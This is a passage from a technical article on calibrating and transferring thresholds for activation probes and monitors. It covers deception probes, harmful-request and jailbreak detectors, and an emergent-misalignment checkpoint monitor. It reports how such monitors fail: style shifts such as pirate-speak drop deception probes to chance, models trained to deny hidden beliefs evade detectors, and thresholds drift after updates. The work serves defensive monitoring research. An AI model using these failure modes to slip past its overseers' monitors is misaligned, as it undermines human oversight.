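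and the weight of 2 has no effect on the threshold. Under this rule, an extra percentage point of false alarms is worthwhile only if it catches at least ten more points of attacks. The test errors they report fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks better than a weight of 5, so the rule they applied may have been stricter still.

They also chose the thresholds on requests unrelated to coding and tested them on coding requests. The rates in the first column therefore stayed low across at least one change of topic.

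### Changes of data and style

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B for a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

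A detector's threshold must be set from the same kind of score that the detector will use. If the detector judges whole responses, pooling the scores of individual tokens is a mistake, because a response of 500 tokens then counts fifty times as much as a response of 10. If short responses tend to have unusual scores, the pooled scores will hardly reflect that.

Even the corrected figure gives little information about false alarms on texts close to deception, such as fiction about liars or honest discussion of fraud. Those texts are rare in ordinary chat, so they hardly affect a threshold set on chat data.

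Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies work on lies that models were trained to tell. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held the belief. For the three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers, median balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones.

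A balanced accuracy of 0.5 can mean that the scores no longer separate lies from honest answers, or that the threshold is in the wrong place. If a new kind of text raised every score by ten standard deviations, the detector would flag everything and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but its AUROC would not change. A new threshold would then fix the detector. If the AUROC has also fallen to 0.5, no threshold will help.

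Style can cause either problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to distinguish answers given under an instruction to be honest from answers given under an instruction to lie. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998. When the models answered in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child, the average AUROC in the largest model fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

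Probes trained on plain text and four of the styles reached an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. Most of this recovery came from reading a different layer, although Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the collapse. With the original training data, AUROC on the same four styles was 0.485 at the old layer and 0.921 at the new one. Training on the extra styles added a smaller but still useful amount.

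A detector may need different thresholds for different styles even if its AUROC within each style is stable. If speaking like a pirate raised every score by one standard deviation, honest and deceptive responses in that style would be as easy to tell apart as before, but the false positive rate at the old threshold would rise from 1% to 9%.

Kumar's data contain another neighbour concept, true answers given under an instruction to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were actually correct, because the model had ignored the instruction. In the two models where he checked, the probe separated these correct answers from the honest ones as well as it separated real lies (AUROCs of 0.998–0.999). If the aim is to detect false statements, these answers belong among the negatives, but the probe would probably fire on nearly all of them.

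### From tokens to texts

Many detectors score every token and fire if any score passes the threshold. That is the same as using the text's highest score, and it makes false alarms accumulate with length. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for a text of n tokens is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 39% for 500 tokens. Keeping the rate at 1% for the whole text would require a rate of about 0.002% per token. Scores of nearby tokens are usually correlated, so false alarms cluster and the real rate for the text is lower, but nobody can work it out from the rate per token alone. The remedy is to apply the quantile rule to whole texts, and to use texts about as long as those the detector will meet.

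A probe's false positive rate can rise sharply with the length of the request. The MultiMax probe fired on 1.12% of short ordinary requests and on 82% of very long ones, which contained the same kind of request with more code around it. Averaging the scores avoids this problem but can miss a short attack, which hardly changes the average of 900,000 tokens. The linear probe that averaged its scores fired on only 0.5% of the long harmless requests, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long ones. The rolling attention probe, which takes the highest average within windows of 10 tokens, missed 3% of those attacks and fired on 1.2% of the long harmless requests.

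The unit of the false positive rate also needs checking. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 7 of 37 deceptive records at a 1% false positive rate, but the paper counted true positives per record and false positives per turn. Records averaged 16 turns, so if turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in 15% of honest records.

The probe's AUROC suggests that the turns were far from independent. Thirty deceptive records scored below that threshold, so any honest record above it outscored all 30. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole records, at most 2.6% of the honest records can have scored above the threshold, and the false alarms must have been concentrated in a few of them.

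Requiring more than one high-scoring token can also reduce false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. These probes often fired on harmless scientific text because of a few technical terms. The researchers averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens, trained the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, and penalised uneven scores on harmless texts. They report a 35.55% improvement in the true positive rate over strong existing probes at a 1% false positive rate.

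The eight windows can overlap almost entirely, so together they may cover as few as 23 tokens. The method filters out isolated spikes but doesn't require evidence from different parts of a text. On more general data about high-stakes situations, the gain over the most similar earlier probe was small, and some simpler probes did slightly better.

### Reliable evidence in the upper tail

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to use the highest token score even though it causes many false alarms. The paper uses images and texts in which people had marked the parts that contain a concept. It compares the scores of tokens inside those parts with scores from samples that lack the concept.

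The scores of tokens inside a concept overlapped heavily with those of tokens outside it. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that reads both text and images, the two distributions became more distinct in deeper layers, but even at the best layer only about 40% of the tokens inside the concept scored above the 98th percentile of those outside it. Many tokens in a passage marked as joyful scored no higher than tokens from passages without joy. Part of the overlap may come from the labels, since a joyful passage also contains many ordinary words.

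However, the highest scores inside the concept were clearly separate from the rest, and most images with a concept had at least one of them. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators. Their detector uses a text's or image's highest token score, with the layer and threshold that give the best F1 on validation data. F1 combines precision with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

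F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compared this with averaging the scores, reading the last token, a random token or a special summary token, and simply asking the model whether the concept was present. These are the F1 scores in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision:

| Data | Average of all tokens | Best alternative | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.69, asking the model | 0.83 |
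| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.51, average | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.71, average | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.51 | 0.55, summary token | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.58, summary token | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35, summary token | 0.45 |

The gain over the best alternative ranges from 6 to 14 points.

Goldberg and colleagues then varied the threshold by choosing what share of the concept's tokens should pass it. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% of those tokens passed. A lower threshold let in more of the concept's tokens, but also so many others that F1 fell. A fixed setting of 10% beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight data sets. For directions from sparse autoencoders, however, the choice of share made little difference.

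A detector can use a threshold that rejects at least nine tenths of the tokens inside a concept, because only one token has to pass for it to flag the text. If a text has 30 tokens inside the concept and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass 96% of the time. Checking many tokens also makes a false alarm more likely, so a very low false positive rate per token is worth the loss of most of the tokens inside the concept.

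Goldberg and colleagues trace the upper tail to attention, the mechanism by which a model copies information between tokens. Suppose part of the attention mechanism both reads and writes along a concept direction. It then changes token i's score to

sᵢ + λ × (weighted average of all tokens' scores)

with weights proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) for each token j. Here λ and γ are positive numbers that set the strength of writing and reading. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high scores, so it gains more. For example, take eight tokens with scores of 2, 1 and six zeros, and let λ and γ both be 0.5. After one step, the scores are 2.54, 1.34 and 0.19. The gap at the top has grown from 1 to 1.20, and the gap below it from 1 to 1.15.

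Repeating the step many times concentrates all the weight on the most extreme tokens. High-scoring tokens then gain almost the same amount and become relatively equal again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers to reach that point. Disabling the parts of the attention mechanism that align with a concept reduced the gap between the tail and the other tokens more than disabling random parts did, which supports this account. The theory doesn't explain why a few tokens score higher to begin with.

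The highest-scoring token isn't the best choice for every concept. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could do real harm. Averaging the activations or learning how much weight to give each token worked better than using the highest-scoring token, the last token or the highest rolling average. How much is at stake depends on the whole conversation, whereas a dog occupies particular parts of an image. One false alarm came from the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit".

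### Why a high AUROC can go with poor detection

McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six data sets unlike their training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the probes detected only about 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while asking Llama-70B directly detected about 55%.

The two figures are consistent because AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of that average. A detector that detected no positives at false positive rates up to 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

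For bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the earlier conversion from AUROC also gives a detector's true positive rate on its own concept:

| AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 98% |

The high-stakes probes did somewhat better than the first row. Real scores often have longer tails than a bell curve, which can raise or lower the true positive rate substantially, so that rate has to be measured at the threshold in use.

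McKenzie and colleagues found that a few examples from the intended setting improved performance more than any choice of probe. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. Setting the threshold also requires such examples, but they can't be the same ones used to train the probe.

### Base rates

Whether a 1% false positive rate is acceptable depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that contain the concept. For a base rate π,

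precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At the high-stakes probes' 43% and 1%, precision is 83% if one conversation in ten is high-stakes, 30% if one in a hundred is, and 4% if one in a thousand is. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would also get 10,000 false alarms, so the number of alarms that people can review is often a better starting point than a round percentage.

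The base rate also affects thresholds chosen by F1, as in the SuperActivator study. Suppose a low threshold gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a high one gives 60% and 0.1%. If half the texts contain the concept, the low threshold has the better F1, 0.92 against 0.75. If only one text in a hundred contains it, the high threshold has the better F1, 0.71 against 0.26. Validation data with a much higher base rate than real use will therefore lead to a threshold that is too low.

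A detector with low precision can still be useful as a filter for a slower and more accurate method. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two methods' outputs, which also worked better than either method alone.

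### Turning scores into probabilities

A raw score of 4.8 has no meaning outside its own detector. Two standard methods convert scores into probabilities, using held-out texts with and without the concept. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores:

p = σ(a × score + b)

Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that can only rise as the score rises. It starts with each text's label, 1 or 0, in order of score. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower average label than the group before it, the method merges the two.

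For the fifteen replies in the opening example, Platt scaling gives a = 1.03 and b = −4.26. Isotonic regression gives four steps:

| Score | Isotonic probability | Platt probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and below | 0% | at most 17% |
| 2.8 to 4.2 | 50% | 20–52% |
| 4.4 to 5.4 | 75% | 57–79% |
| 7.0 | 100% | 95% |

Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but it overfits to noise when there is little data. For example, its 100% estimate is based on a single reply. Platt scaling needs fewer examples, but its estimates will be wrong if the true relationship doesn't resemble a logistic curve.

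Both sets of probabilities assume the base rate of the calibration data, where a third of the replies were deceptive. For a new base rate π′, the odds p/(1 − p) have to be multiplied by

[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If only 1% of replies in use are deceptive, the reply that scored 7.0 has a 28% chance of being deceptive, down from 95%.

Probabilities make it possible to set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a deceptive reply is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should fire whenever the probability of deception exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Probabilities would also help with the high-stakes probes, whose outputs consistently underestimated the stakes. But neither method makes a detector better at telling concepts apart. Platt scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. A neighbour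 concept that raises the raw score will raise the probability too.

### Many detectors at once

If each of the 1,036 contrasts of Scherbakov and colleagues had a detector set to a 1% false positive rate, a neutral text would set off about ten detectors on average. Correlation between detectors does not change this average, but it makes the false alarms cluster, so that some texts set off dozens and others none. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running more than 50 probes on every conversation. With a 1% false positive rate each, 50 independent probes would raise at least one false alarm on 39% of neutral texts.

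A common threshold for all the detectors requires a common scale. The usual one is the standardised score,

z = (score − average on neutral text) / standard deviation on neutral text

which counts how many standard deviations a score lies above the neutral average. Equal standardised scores don't guarantee equal false positive rates. A score above 4 has a probability of 0.003% under a bell curve but about 0.3% under one common heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). At 2.33, the two differ much less, at 1% and 1.4%.

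To limit false alarms across all 1,036 detectors together, one can take each neutral text's highest standardised score and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima. Only 1% of neutral texts then set off any detector, however correlated the detectors are. If the detectors were independent and their scores normally distributed, this threshold would be about 4.27. The illustrative detector would then catch 77% of its target texts, compared with 99.6% when used alone with a threshold of 2.33. If the detectors were correlated, the threshold would be lower and the detector would miss fewer target texts.

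*AgentDecept* gives a small real example of this drawback. It combined probes for falsification, concealment and evasive wording into a detector that fires when any one of them does. At a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, the combined detector caught 14 of 39 deceptive records, while the falsification probe alone caught 21 of 37. Almost all the deceptive records involved falsification, so the two extra probes added false alarms but could catch few additional deceptive records.

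## Can a threshold be carried from one model to another?

Standardised scores let many detectors in one model share a threshold. Sharing one across models is harder, because the same raw threshold can be far above any score in one model and below the average score on neutral texts in another. It works better to reuse the rule for choosing the threshold, such as requiring a 1% false positive rate on the same texts in every model. Two detectors that follow this rule can still behave very differently on other texts.

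### Why raw scores differ

In this illustrative example, a detector for the same concept gives bell-shaped cosine scores on neutral text in two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average neutral score | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Neutral texts above 0.08 | about one in a billion | 69% |
| Threshold for 1% false positives | 0.043 | 0.193 |

Models can differ in these ways even if they represent the concept in the same way. Take the earlier example, in which every activation had a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 5. If the concept direction has a cosine of 0.11 with the shared part, the scores centre on about 0.10. Their spread depends on how many dimensions the individual parts use. If the concept direction is spread across the same axes as the individual parts, an effective dimension of 2,000 gives a standard deviation of 0.01,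 and one of 125 gives 0.04.

Dot-product scores also depend on activation length. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that average activation length differed about 80-fold across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### What each remedy makes equal

| Remedy | What becomes equal across models | Data needed from each model | What can still differ |
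|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by activation length | Units | Any typical text | Centre and spread of the scores |
| Standardise | Average and spread on neutral text | Neutral text | Shape of the upper tail |
| Match false positive rates | Share of reference texts above the threshold | More neutral text | Rates on all other texts |
| Fit an increasing map to a common scale | Average meaning of a score | Labelled or rated examples | Order of the scores |

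Dividing by length would not help in the example, because cosine similarity already does this. It does help with steering. Scherbakov and colleagues multiply each direction by the layer's average activation length, so a strength of 0.5 means half the length of a typical activation in any model. But the same relative strength doesn't have the same effect in every model. When Nghiem and colleagues scaled steering this way, at least 90% of answers stayed coherent at a strength of 0.5 in three models, but in Gemma the strength had to be lowered to 0.25.

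Standardising corrects both the centre and the spread. If a detector has a threshold T in a model where neutral scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the corresponding threshold in a model with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ is

T′ = μ₁ + (T − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Model A's threshold of 0.0433 becomes 0.10 + 0.0233 × 4 = 0.193 in model B, which is the correct threshold for that model. This method works with little data if the distribution of scores is bell-shaped. With 100 neutral texts and a target of 1%, the true false positive rate would usually be between 0.3% and 2.6%, a much narrower range than the quantile rule gives.

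With more data, it's safer to apply the quantile rule separately in each model. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) extends this idea to every threshold at once. The paper deals with security detectors, whose raw scores keep changing because developers retrain them often. For each release, it uses only harmless inputs to fit an increasing map from raw scores to a common scale. A common score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. Systems that use these scores can then keep their thresholds when the detector changes.

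Berlin tested the map on credit-card fraud. He fitted it on 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured false positive rates on another 139,315. The rates were 1.02% for a target of 1% and 0.1005% for a target of 0.1%. The map was accurate for one detector when the harmless data stayed the same, but the experiment didn't cover a sequence of releases or a concept detector.

The last remedy converts scores into something other than a false positive rate, such as the probability of deception or a human rating. It fits Platt scaling, isotonic regression or a similar method separately for each model.

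### What matching leaves unequal

Suppose detectors in two models both have a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above the neutral average. A neighbour concept raises the score by 1 standard deviation in the first model and by 3 in the second. Both detectors fire on 1% of neutral texts, but the first fires on 9% of the neighbour's examples and the second on 75%. Their true positive rates can differ too. If the target concept adds 5 standard deviations in the first model and 3 in the second, the first detector catches 99.6% of its examples and the second catches 75%.

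Overlaps between concepts vary across models. Nghiem and colleagues built directions for seven traits in each of four models. They asked 30 questions under system prompts that told the model to show a trait or its opposite, and took the difference in means at the last token. The table gives average cosines among the four traits they consider aligned (honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility), among the other three (sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence), and between the two groups. The last column shows the result of applying the earlier illustrative model, with a neighbour of strength 5, to the second group's average cosine.

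| Model | Among aligned traits | Among the other three | Between the groups | Illustrative false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 | 31% |

The cosines have the same sign in all four models but differ in size. Qwen's 0.01 may also result from positive and negative cosines cancelling out. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the pattern. One prompt for the opposite of power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", which pushes the directions for power-seeking and corrigibility apart in every model. The prompts were the same for every model, so they can't explain why the cosines differ between models, but the layers and chat formats also varied and may have contributed.

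The close agreement between models' concept maps was mostly about which concepts are nearest to each other. That order can stay the same even if one model's cosines are all much smaller, so the agreement doesn't rule out such differences.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) gives a more direct example, testing detectors that use a model's activations to recognise jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The thresholds were set to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. With the thresholds set on curated instructions, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

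Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so some error was inevitable, but chance alone would rarely raise a 5% rate above 9%. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts worked better on another collection of them, though still imperfectly. The shared reference text should therefore resemble the text the detectors will be used on.

### Six text encoders on one human scale

Tacheny has tested the last remedy most thoroughly, but on text encoders rather than concept detectors. An encoder's cosine compares two sentences, but thresholds raise the same problem. For example, a program that removes duplicate texts may treat two texts as duplicates when their cosine reaches 0.8.

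The study used the STS Benchmark, in which people rated how similar two sentences are. Tacheny fitted a separate map for each of six encoders on 5,749 rated pairs and tested it on another 1,379. He tried three kinds of increasing map: the S-shaped curve of Platt scaling, a more flexible curve called beta calibration, and the step function of isotonic regression. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at least 0.8 out of 1. Precision here is the share of accepted pairs with such a rating.

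| Encoder | Pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

Before calibration, precision ranged from 29% to 73%. The low figures for e5-base and gte-base reflect how many pairs the threshold accepted, not a failure to recognise similar sentences. Only 24.5% of pairs were similar, so a threshold that accepts 84.5% of pairs can't have a precision above 29%. Precision for gte-base reached that limit, which means it found practically all the similar pairs. At the same raw threshold, all-mpnet found only about half of them. After calibration, precision was between 79%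 and 86% for every encoder and every kind of map.

Calibration also reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.18 to between 0.07 and 0.08. Part of the remaining gap arises because encoders rank some pairs differently. Depending on the encoders, two encoders ranked two pairs in opposite orders in 8.0–14.8% of comparisons. Increasing maps preserve each encoder's ranking, so they cannot make the two encoders' scores match on both pairs in these cases.

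The choice of map mattered only at the top of the scale. The S-shaped curve never reached 0.9 on the test pairs, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted none of them. The other two maps can go higher.

The calibrated scores were too low when Tacheny applied the same maps to two further collections, SICK-R and STR-2022, where people had rated how related two sentences are. Ratings of relatedness tend to be higher than ratings of similarity, because "doctor" and "hospital", for example, are related without being similar. The scores were too low for every encoder on both collections, and for three of the six encoders they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. The average gap between encoders was still less than half what it was with raw cosines, because the errors all went in the same direction.

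If people label a reference set using a broad definition of deception, concept detectors may agree across models and still give the wrong probabilities for a narrower definition.

### A monitor built on seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues used their trait directions to build a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The monitor evaluates checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) rather than individual texts.

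At each checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts and averages the activations. It takes the dot product of this average with each of the seven directions, subtracts the value from before training, and divides by the original activation length. The seven results measure how far the model has moved. A regressor, a formula fitted to examples, uses them to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

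Dividing by activation length didn't make the four models interchangeable, so each has its own regressor, fitted to training runs on four data sets. Nghiem and colleagues then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three other data sets. They counted 217 of these as dangerous because GPT-4o rated more than 6% of their answers as misaligned. The monitors missed 4 of the 217 (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 251 (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

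These results come from random forests, which average many decision trees. Gradient boosting, which also uses decision trees, had a false positive rate of 11.6%. The choice of directions mattered even more. Random forests that used directions for seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

The monitor then had to cope with changes it had not been calibrated for:

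| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | |
| Training all the weights | 21.5–21.7% | not reported |
| Transfer to Qwen 14B, a larger model | 100% | 16.4% |
| Rewording the prompts used to build the directions | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Starting from a misaligned model | too many to be reliable | still unreliable |

The original runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Training all the weights moved the activations as far in 10 steps as LoRA had in about 60. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.93, but its alarm threshold no longer fit the scores.

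Without recalibration, a simple linear regressor missed 34.5% of the dangerous checkpoints on Qwen 14B, far fewer than the random forest. Decision trees can only return averages of their training labels, which may explain why the random forest failed on an unfamiliar range of values. Phi-4, another 14B model, needed much less adjustment. Successful transfer to one new model is therefore weak evidence that transfer to the next will succeed.

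Rewording the prompts can also make recalibration necessary, even when the model stays the same. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the old ones, and the AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984. But the monitor missed almost five times as many dangerous checkpoints at the same alarm level.

Recalibration also needs examples of what the monitor should catch. When Nghiem and colleagues removed most of the dangerous runs from the calibration data, two models had no dangerous examples left and a third had only three. The monitors for these three models then missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test.

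### Fine-tuned versions and new releases

A new version of a model usually has the same number of dimensions as the old one, so the old detector still runs on it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens if nobody adjusts it. They trained logistic regression probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then replaced the model with a later public version and left the probe and threshold alone. These are 6 of their 18 main comparisons:

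| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat version | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
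| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The last row is more dangerous because the detector raised fewer alarms. Someone who tracked only the number of alarms might have thought the détector had improved, while it was missing nearly two thirds of harmful prompts. Neither problem was visible in AUROC, which changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

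The false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 comparisons in the first phase of the study, which mostly covered base models and their chat versions. In the second phase, which mostly covered updates to chat models, it doubled in 2 of 9 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Chat models may be more stable, but the prompt format also differed between the phases, so the cause is uncertain.

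Most of the change in the false positive rate came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the new average and standard deviation, then calculated the false positive rate. This predicted the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests planned in advance. Many of those rates had hardly changed, which made them easy to match. Of the 22 that had clearly changed, adjusting both the average and the spread worked for 17, while adjusting the average alone worked for 9.

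The direction of an update matters as well as its size. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety training data. After 25 steps, the average harmless activation had moved 29 standard deviations with the general data and 51 with the safety data. The cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was −0.001 for the general data and 0.041 for the safety data. Multiplying length by cosine gives the movement along the probe, about −0.04 for the general data and 2.1 for the safety data. Even a cosine of 0.04 can therefore shift a detector's scores substantially if the activations move far enough. At the worst layer, the false positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training.

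Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine first-phase comparisons, so a 1% target gave average rates of 0.98–1.02%. The reset also removed the apparent gain in detection. For the first Mistral update, the true positive rate was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% originally.

Setting the threshold from unlabelled user traffic is riskier than setting it from stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim also tried placing the new threshold at the same rank in new traffic as the old threshold had in old traffic. When the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, this method raised the threshold so much that the detector caught only 21–32% of the harmful prompts.

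Resetting a threshold to correct the overall false positive rate doesn't necessarily correct the rate on neighbouring concepts. In the Phi update, false positives rose by a factor of only 1.2 on ordinary harmless prompts, but more than doubled on XSTest's harmless prompts, which are written to sound dangerous. A new threshold based on ordinary prompts would hardly differ from the old one, so most of the increase on XSTest would remain.

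### Mapping activations from one version to another

Sometimes a probe's ranking of examples also gets worse. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal in two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA or a related method lowered it by that much in 43–54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all their cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

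The AUROC never fell this far in Shire and Kim's main comparisons, or on average in their own nine LoRA runs. The difference may come from how they built their probes. Shire and Kim used thousands of examples, averaged over tokens and chose the best layer, while Duan used at most 1,000 examples per concept, read the last token and included layers at many depths.

Duan repaired the damaged probes by mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's. The method runs the same unlabelled texts through both versions, finds the matrix that best converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but the standard was lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

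The threshold also needs resetting after mapping, because a map that restores the ranking may still leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tested the old threshold with two kinds of map. With ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix, the false positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. The penalty tends to shrink the differences between converted activations, which would reduce the spread of the scores. With an orthogonal Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections, the rate was off by that much in 13 of 27 tests.

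According to Shire and Kim, Tsatsos found that the angle between two models' safety directions was a poor guide to whether a probe would still work. A high cosine between the old and new directions may therefore not be a good reason to keep the probe.

These maps connect versions of the same model. For a model with a different design, it is usually easier to learn the direction again. The texts used to build the direction can be reused, and Scherbakov and colleagues used the same collection of stories for six models.

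### A recalibration procedure

The procedure needs four sets of texts, which should be stored as texts rather than scores so that each new model can read them. Berlin gives a rule for the size of the harmless sets. To estimate a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, one needs about

n = 4 / (r²p)

| Set | Suggested size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with and without the concept | as many as the original direction used | Learning the direction again |
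| Harmless texts typical of real use | 1,600 for a 1% rate within ±50%, or 6,400 within ±25% | Setting the threshold |
| Harmless texts for each important neighbour | 640 for a 10% rate within ±25% | Checking for entanglement |
| Texts with the target concept | 300 for a 75% true positive rate within about 5 points | Checking detection |

1. Recalibrate after any change to the weights, the layer, the prompt format or the examples behind the direction. After quantisation alone, start by counting alarms on the harmless texts and on the target texts, since many detectors will still work.
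2. For a new version of the same model, run the old detector on the target and harmless texts and calculate its AUROC. If that has fallen, map the activations or learn the direction again. For a different model, learn the direction and choose the layer from scratch.
3. Set the threshold with the quantile rule on the typical harmless texts. If only about a hundred are available, use their average and standard deviation instead, and treat the result as provisional.
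4. Check the threshold on separate harmless texts. These need to be about as numerous as the ones that set it, or the check will be too imprecise to reveal a moderate error.
5. Measure the false positive rate on each neighbour and the true positive rate on the target. If a neighbour exceeds its limit, raise the threshold or correct the direction, then measure both rates again.
6. If other systems use the scores, fit a map from raw scores to false positive rates for each model. Fit a map to probabilities only if the labelled examples use the right definition of the concept, and adjust it for how common the concept is in use.
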